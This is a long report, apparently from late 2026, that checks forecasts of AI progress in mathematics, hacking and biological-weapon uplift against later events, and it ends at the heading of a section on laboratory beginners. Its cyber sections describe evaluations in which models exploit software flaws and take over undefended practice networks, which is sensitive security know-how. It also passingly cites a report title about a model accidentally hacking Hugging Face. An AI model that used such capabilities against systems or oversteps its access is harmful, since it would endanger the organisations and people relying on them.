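In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. According to Todd, the median answer was that AI would solve a major unsolved problem in about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Other forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a round of its LEAP expert panel, from Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize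 Problem before 2030?* and from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). The dates for the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, are Metaculus forecasts reported in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| When | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI solves a major open problem | About 2054 |
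| July 2025 | Manifold traders | AI solves a Millennium problem | 31% before 2030 |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves one or substantially helps | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 |
| Mid-2026 | Metaculus (17 forecasters) | AI solves one independently | December 2035 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s |
| November 2026 | Metaculus | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | About 2035 |

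On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

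The lowest LEAP forecasts for 2027 may get the best scores. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so one from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland says he gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule. If the judges apply the rule as he read it, his Brier score will be 0.0004, while anyone who foresaw the Navier–Stokes result and answered 90% will score 0.81. The panel's 2027 forecasts are therefore poor evidence of what its members thought AI could do. Their 20% for 2030 is better evidence, although a solution had to be published by 2028 to count.

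### Who came closest?

In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Ernest Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called this "pure fantasy". They pointed out that AI systems had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on their own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. They also argued that olympiad skills are far from the most important in research, and that neither company had explained why its new system worked so well.

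By July 2026, when Schmidt's year ended, AI had settled several well-known conjectures, but whether that made it a world-class mathematician was still debatable. In an August essay, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That judgment became much harder to defend after October, so Schmidt was either right or a few months early.

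It isn't clear that Schmidt had a method. He gave no probability and no test for "world-class", and the published accounts of his forecast mention no calculation. Todd found that AI company leaders had in general been only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Someone who adjusted Schmidt's forecast for that delay would have done well, but Todd worked out the delay afterwards, from a period of unusually fast progress.

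Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had better grounds for his forecast. In January 2025 he said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and might do so in a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. He was about two months out on the date, although OpenAI, not DeepMind, announced the solution. Hassabis knew how the work was going, but outsiders had to decide whether to believe him. Mayland partly believed him, and the statement was what most influenced his forecast of 40% by 2030, twice the panel's median. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Institute had said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the Millennium problems.

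In December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200 with 41 days to spare. Mowshowitz, who reports the bet, nonetheless thinks the odds were far too generous to Litt, because Schwartz could win only if progress was absurdly fast.

The most precise forecast was almost certainly luck. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk wrote that the Riemann hypothesis would fall on 21 November, the day the checkers confirmed the proof. The same post predicted that Gödel's theorem, which was proved in 1931, would fall the following February. If a thousand people each pick a day in the coming year at random, we should expect two or three to be right.

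### Did open problems need new ideas?

Todd says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Many mathematicians expected the same. Just after the olympiad result, Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison 2025). He noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. But he acknowledged that some of the obstacles might soon disappear.

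In February 2026, the Fields Medal winner Martin Hairer still thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'". He said in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea.

Hairer may well have been right about the models of the time. The mistake was to infer that open problems were out of reach, because a problem can stay open for decades without needing a new idea. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime, but he found that the proof used many things that people had already toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

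To Keating, the full Riemann proof looked completely different at first glance. Alpöge says that it descends from an older argument for a simpler setting, and that he chose the general direction before Claude far outpaced him. So the proof may contain new ideas, but it also grew out of known ones, and mathematicians will need time to work out how much of it is new.

Nobody could have settled this question in 2024, when there were hardly any AI attempts on serious open problems to study. In the first half of 2026, Google's Thang Luong told Nature that current models could write proofs of at most three or four pages and that the company's internal models might soon reach ten, but that a hundred pages was beyond them. By October, many of OpenAI's papers ran to over 100 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Going from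 four pages to 100 takes four to five doublings, so the length of proofs was doubling roughly every month or two. Page counts are a crude measure, but anyone who had tracked them would have seen the limit rising.

AI's results became hard to dismiss in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that the mathematician Noga Alon called it arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry. In July, AI proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture and disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Expectations still changed slowly. In August, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz suggested to a colleague that AI might one day prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on for over a decade, and he thought she was joking. OpenAI released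 a proof two months later. In mid-October, after the quasi-Riemann proof and five weeks before the full one, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" for the Riemann hypothesis, according to a list of failed predictions that Mowshowitz quotes.

### Checking, benchmarks and unreleased models

Mathematical answers are either right or wrong, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning. Forecasters could have known this by September 2024, when OpenAI published its first results from reasoning training, and the more optimistic LEAP panellists did cite it. It was a good reason to expect mathematics to advance sooner than fields where success is harder to judge, but it did not indicate when. One sceptical panellist doubted that the training that had brought models towards expert level would take them past it, because someone has to supply problems with a checkable reward.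 Even OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, says in Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* that in 2021 he would have called the next five years of progress "crazy".

Benchmark saturation explains little of why forecasters missed these results. The best FrontierMath score reached 94% only in September 2026, the month of the Navier–Stokes result, so the benchmark was far from saturated when people made most of these forecasts. Low scores on its hardest tier misled some LEAP panellists, who cited solve rates below 10% as a reason to think the Millennium problems were far off. Saturation became a problem only in the two months before the Riemann proof.

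Secrecy was a more important reason. Unreleased models won olympiad gold, disproved the unit distance conjecture, solved Navier–Stokes and wrote the October manuscripts. But a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, proved the cycle double cover conjecture in one hour, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In August OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model had solved ten open problems. Users then got two public models to prove one of the same results, the existence of non-sofic groups, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Those users had the advantage of knowing that the problem could be solved and was therefore worth the effort.

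OpenAI also gave a fairly direct warning with the Astra results. Its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems and had solved no Millennium problem "yet". But he added that it had spent little on each and could extend the models' thinking time much further. The Navier–Stokes announcement came the next month.

Outsiders could have run a similar experiment earlier in the summer. At the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the computation behind Astra's ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 each, not counting failed attempts. A university department could have tried a hundred open problems for about $20,000. The public models would probably have solved fewer than Astra did, but the department could have based its forecasts on a measured success rate rather than on arguments about whether machines can have new ideas.

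## Was the 2026 jump in hacking ability foreseen?

AI's progress in hacking came with much more public warning than its results in mathematics. By the end of 2025, government analysts, OpenAI and several forecasters had written that models were quickly getting better at attacking computer systems. They were right about the direction, but the largest step came sooner than their forecasts and trend lines implied. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at turning software flaws into working attacks that the company decided not to release it generally.

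### Warnings before April 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Many of its hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which published these results that December, estimated that performance in some areas, including the length of hacking tasks that models could complete on their own, was doubling every eight months.

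*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published in April 2025 as part of the *AI 2027* scenario, was the most precise of the early forecasts. Dean expected the best model inside the leading company to solve 80% of the Cybench hacking tasks by December 2025 and all of them by December 2026. The best public score at the end of 2025 was 82%. Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would take. He expected it to grow from 50 minutes in December 2025 to five hours in December 2026.

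Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. Its analysts judged it "highly likely" (roughly 80% to 90% on the British government's standard scale) that the most significant development would be AI help with finding and exploiting flaws. They thought fully automated, advanced attacks were "unlikely" (roughly 25% to 35%) before 2027. They also sensibly warned that technical surprise was likely, but didn't identify a particular surprise that people could prepare for.

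OpenAI's warning followed on 10 December. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that success on capture-the-flag tests had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the rise to continue and would plan as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level on its risk scale according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A model at that level can break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion. OpenAI gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the warning's accuracy, but a company that treats every new model as possibly dangerous has less need to predict which one will be.

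The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its forecasters about harm instead of ability. Its question was whether an AI-enabled attack attributed to a state would seriously disrupt infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Their final estimate was 4%, and no such attack happened. That was a good forecast, although they made the final estimate when the question was about to close. The result is also weak evidence about what models could do, since a capable model causes no disruption if nobody uses it for an attack.

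### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a month of testing at Anthropic. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

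A month earlier, in March, Anthropic had written that its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, which had exploited flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anyone who took the March statement as a guide to the next model would have been badly misled. Anthropic began testing that model at about the time it published the statement.

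Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. They attributed its hacking ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at fixing flaws. Outsiders can't inspect the training to check this. But AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling about every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it put the doubling time for METR's software tasks at 4.2 months. One would expect similar rates if hacking depends mostly on general programming skill.

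If the explanation is right, anyone who wanted a warning would have had to test each generally better model for hacking and score the steps of an attack separately, as one can score a sum digit by digit. Looking for a project to train a hacking model would not have given them a warning.

AISI's simulated attack on a company network shows why. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The number of completed steps rose much less dramatically:

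| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, average steps completed out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated network, full takeovers in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full control gained in 41 cases | 0 | 21 |

The last two tests, which academic researchers developed with help from Anthropic and others, measure whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already described to it. ExploitBench also gives credit for 16 intermediate achievements (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Models before Opus 4.6 could trigger the flaws but got almost no further, while Opus 4.6 made partial progress. The benchmark came out only after the Mythos announcement, but if it had been available in February 2026, this finer score would have shown a change two months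 before Mythos Preview.

AISI also found that Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A newer version, which AISI tested later, completed the simulated company network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in three of ten. Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

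### How far ahead of the trend?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most thorough public attempt to measure the jump. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, using a modified version of the method behind its general capabilities index, and compared each model with a straight line fitted to progress since early 2025.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On the earlier trend, this level of ability would have arrived around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap, so the index is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend than of how far it was ahead of GPT-5.5.

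The result depends on some judgement. ExploitGym estimated that only 60% to 70% of the software flaws it includes could lead to a full attack under the default settings, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Any ceiling of 50% or more would have given much the same result. Many of the other scores came from AI companies testing their own models, but the independent AISI tests also showed a large gain and were among those that contributed most to the jump in the index.

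Saturated benchmarks had made the gain hard to see. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench and on another widely used hacking test, and GPT-5.5 did too on the second test. Carlini and colleagues found that their internal benchmarks were also mostly saturated, so they turned to looking for new flaws in real software. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public benchmark for exploiting flaws was hard enough when Anthropic announced the model.

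People who called Mythos Preview a leap and people who argued it was nothing special were often talking about different versions of the model, the early one and the April one, which added to the confusion. On 30 April, for example, Willison (2026) reported that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, which was true of the early version.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Nearly all of Epoch AI's index concerns *exploiting* flaws, which means using a known weakness to make a system do something it shouldn't. *Finding* flaws is a separate ability, and an attacker needs both to use an unknown weakness. The evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance is much weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

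The 2026 rise in recorded software flaws may reflect the scale of the search as well as a jump in ability. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Anthropic's new model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a search on that scale with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues spent almost $20,000 on a thousand runs to search one operating system. The run that found its most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

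The security startup AISLE claims that some small, downloadable models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's hacking ability. This suggests the ability was less new than it looked, although recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of networking software, were also unimpressed. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that those tools were already very good. But the case is hard to learn from, because people had checked curl so thoroughly that even a far better model might have found little.

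Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI is more cautious, and its view fits the evidence better. It thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws were serious. That could matter a great deal in practice, since a person has to check each report.

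### What the warnings got right

The NCSC had identified the right development eleven months in advance, and OpenAI had correctly expected rapid progress to continue. An organisation that took either warning seriously had good reason to start fixing its security in 2025. Neither warning included a date or any indication that the ability to exploit flaws would go from very rare to routine between one Anthropic model and the next.

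Extrapolating AISI's trend lines would not have predicted the date either. In the institute's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that task length doubled every eight months, it would reach about 28 minutes by 7 April 2026. AISI had internally estimated a faster doubling time of 4.7 months in February, but did not publish it until May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Even at that rate, the task length would reach only about 40 minutes by 7 April.

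Mythos Preview then completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to estimate its time horizon precisely, but the horizon was very probably measured in hours. AISI had also limited how much text the models could process on each task, because without the limit they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Dean came closer, though he also expected slower progress than occurred. AISI's 20-hour network attack would take five people four hours if they could split the work perfectly. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded at it six times in ten, which roughly matches the five-hour hacking horizon that Dean expected in December 2026. The comparison is loose because it rests on one undefended practice network. The *AI 2027 Tracker* similarly notes that the scenario had an AI finding unknown flaws in this way in early 2027, about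 a year later than it happened.

One published trend did keep pace with the jump. In 2025, Anthropic and its collaborators had tested models on *smart contracts*, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and added up how much money each model could steal in a simulation. The total had been doubling every 1.1 months. Cheng and colleagues found that it had since been doubling every 0.7 months and that Mythos Preview fit that trend, although the researchers had expected growth to level off eventually. The updated test used only 12 contracts, so exploiting one additional valuable contract could raise a model's total sharply.

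None of these forecasts gave a probability that the jump would come early. The closest was the NCSC's "unlikely", which referred to fully automated, advanced attacks. A takeover of a practice network with no defenders suggests that the 25% to 35% chance meant by "unlikely" was not too high, but it doesn't show that the NCSC was wrong.

### Project Glasswing and the patching gap

Anthropic used its early knowledge of Mythos Preview to help defenders before attackers had anything similar. Under Project Glasswing, it let selected companies and open-source developers use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. After a month, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of these were unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports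 that 1,726 had been validated, of which 1,094 were confirmed as serious.

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), showed that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source developers and knew of fixes for 97. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes. The share of flaws fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still open tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At the average pace between those dates, developers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

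Some developers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and the dashboard doesn't cover the partners' own products. Its figures are also disputed. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed the published records after five months and found many discrepancies in Anthropic's data, though it considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

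The head start was also shorter than it looked. Within about three weeks of the announcement, anyone could use GPT-5.5, which was comparable to the early version of Mythos Preview. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months. It took less time by one measure, the ability to take over AISI's simulated company network. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale that summer, could do this consistently.

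Companies can block some harmful requests to a model that runs on their own computers, but they lose that control once people download an open-weight model. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter issue dated the day before the Mythos announcement, summarised a study that found a leading open-weight model 5.7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI later put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Counting from April, defenders could expect a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, or somewhat later if an unusually large jump takes longer to match. Most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard were still open at the end of that period.

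OpenAI gave a more specific warning about Astra, its next major model, before releasing it. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level on its scale. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the level and said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

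Between those two announcements, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals, water treatment plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). That may be enough time to install existing fixes, but it is much too short to replace old equipment or for volunteer developers to work through thousands of reports.

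### Weaknesses in cryptography

Later in 2026, testing showed that AI could help find weaknesses in cryptography, which protects passwords, payments and private messages with mathematical problems meant to be too hard for attackers to solve. Such weaknesses could affect far more than individual programs. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on a newer signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a standard cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

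On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, published by OpenAI, researchers made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before the public and consulted it on what to disclose. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The newer *post-quantum* standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are not affected.

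US officials sounded more worried. The National Security Agency (NSA) had warned a few days earlier of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

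The companies found this ability before they released the models, so the warning could be useful without a forecast. How useful it was depends on how soon somebody else finds the same weaknesses. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't work out how long the government had known. Both companies say they now intend to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now as they had planned.

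## How have warnings about biological weapons held up?

AI companies have warned since 2023 that models could soon help people without specialist training to make biological weapons. Models later matched top virologists on a written test, years earlier than most experts had forecast. But in a 2025 laboratory study, beginners who could use AI models were no more likely to complete the main tasks than those who had only the internet. The difference between these results makes the warning harder to judge than the ones about hacking, where testers could watch a model take over a practice network.

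### The 2023 warning

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a US Senate subcommittee after his company had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge that people can't get from Google or textbooks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that models at the time could fill in some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He warned that extending the trend by two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that models would be able to fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised similar concerns in the Senate that March.

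Amodei based his extrapolation on the growth of what goes into a model. He estimated that the number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6- to 20-fold a year, or roughly 30- to 8,000-fold over his forecast of two to three years. The calculation doesn't show how much growth a model would need before it could guide a beginner, so Amodei had to rely on his company's judgement of how close the 2023 models already were to doing that.

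Amodei's forecast window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. The warning is still difficult to score, because "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%, and because it applied only if guardrails were not put in place. Companies did add guardrails, so a lack of attacks would not prove him wrong. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a version of the warning without that condition, which makes it a bolder forecast. The fairest test of what he wrote is whether a model without safeguards could give a non-expert the missing help, which researchers can study directly.

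### OpenAI's early-warning trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to answer five research questions, which covered the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.

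Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The same month, researchers at RAND, who had tested small teams instead of individuals, concluded that language models did not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that both conclusions might overstate the results. OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects, so the trial could not rule out a moderate uplift, although the phrase "at most" does.

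The students' result is especially hard to interpret. Only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The students used a version that could refuse, so their smaller gain may partly reflect its safeguards. The trial's evidence is therefore least reliable for people without expertise, the group the warnings were mainly about.

OpenAI had hoped that a trial like this could serve as a tripwire. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern. On almost every question, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not know how large an increase would be meaningful, which limited the trial's use as a tripwire.

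### What experts expected

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various levels of ability, or if companies and governments took precautions.

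One of those levels concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong and how to fix it. Three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Most people in the study thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched that team in April 2025, within months of the survey, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

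| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are AI companies' measures against *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts expected the two together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. If they are right, it matters less that they misjudged when the ability would arrive, as long as the safeguards are ready in time.

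In the second and third rows, the median estimate is slightly higher for a high score on a written test than for half of all non-experts actually being able to make a virus, even though the test score ought to be less alarming. These medians come from separate questions, so the small difference may mean nothing. But the experts do seem to have treated the test score as nearly equivalent to the practical ability, and later evidence gives good reason to doubt that it is.

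A later survey also suggests that they overestimated how much the test result would matter. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question after o3 had matched the virologists on the test. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline and a fifth of what the first group had predicted if AI passed the test. The respondents were different, so the lower estimate may not mean that anyone changed their mind. The later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should, if anything, have raised the estimate.

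### "We cannot rule it out"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. The company's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that the protections were necessary.

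After releasing the previous model in February, Anthropic had already decided to protect the next one whether or not tests showed a need, partly so that it could fix any problems before the protections became essential. The main protection was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's replies and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

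OpenAI followed in July, when it classed ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, which the AI Digest respondents had thought unlikely. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its previous models had already been close to that level, and the new one was a little better. OpenAI argued that a model can cross a threshold through a series of steps, none of which seems large enough on its own to justify action.

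OpenAI's test results were mixed:

| Test | ChatGPT agent compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Fixing virology experiments | Above the average expert, but so was every model tested, including the much older GPT-4o |
| Correcting errors in laboratory procedures | Below the median expert |
| Know-how that people usually gain from experience | Above four-fifths of experts, but below their combined answers |

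The virology test was clearly no longer useful as a warning, since models had passed the human average long before anyone thought they needed the "High" safeguards. OpenAI asked seven specialists to spend several hours with a version of the agent that would not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

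Both companies had chosen to add safeguards unless they had evidence that a model was safe, rather than follow the usual practice of waiting for evidence that it was dangerous. This is sensible if leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do much more harm than restricting a safe one unnecessarily. If it would do 100 times as much harm, for example, restrictions that work are worth having once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%, and no existing test can show that the chance is that low.

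The decisions are therefore weak evidence that Amodei's warning came true, although Opus 4 came out just two months before the period he had warned about began. A company with poor tests will conclude sooner that it "cannot rule out" an ability than a company with good tests, even if their models are identical.

The precautions have also lasted. In August 2026, OpenAI still treated its newest ChatGPT models as High in biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Update*. By then Anthropic was treating several Claude models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes. But treating a model as dangerous does not establish that it is, and about three years after Amodei's testimony, Anthropic could not tell whether he had been right. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a mid-2026 summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos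 5, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons.

### Beginners in a laboratory

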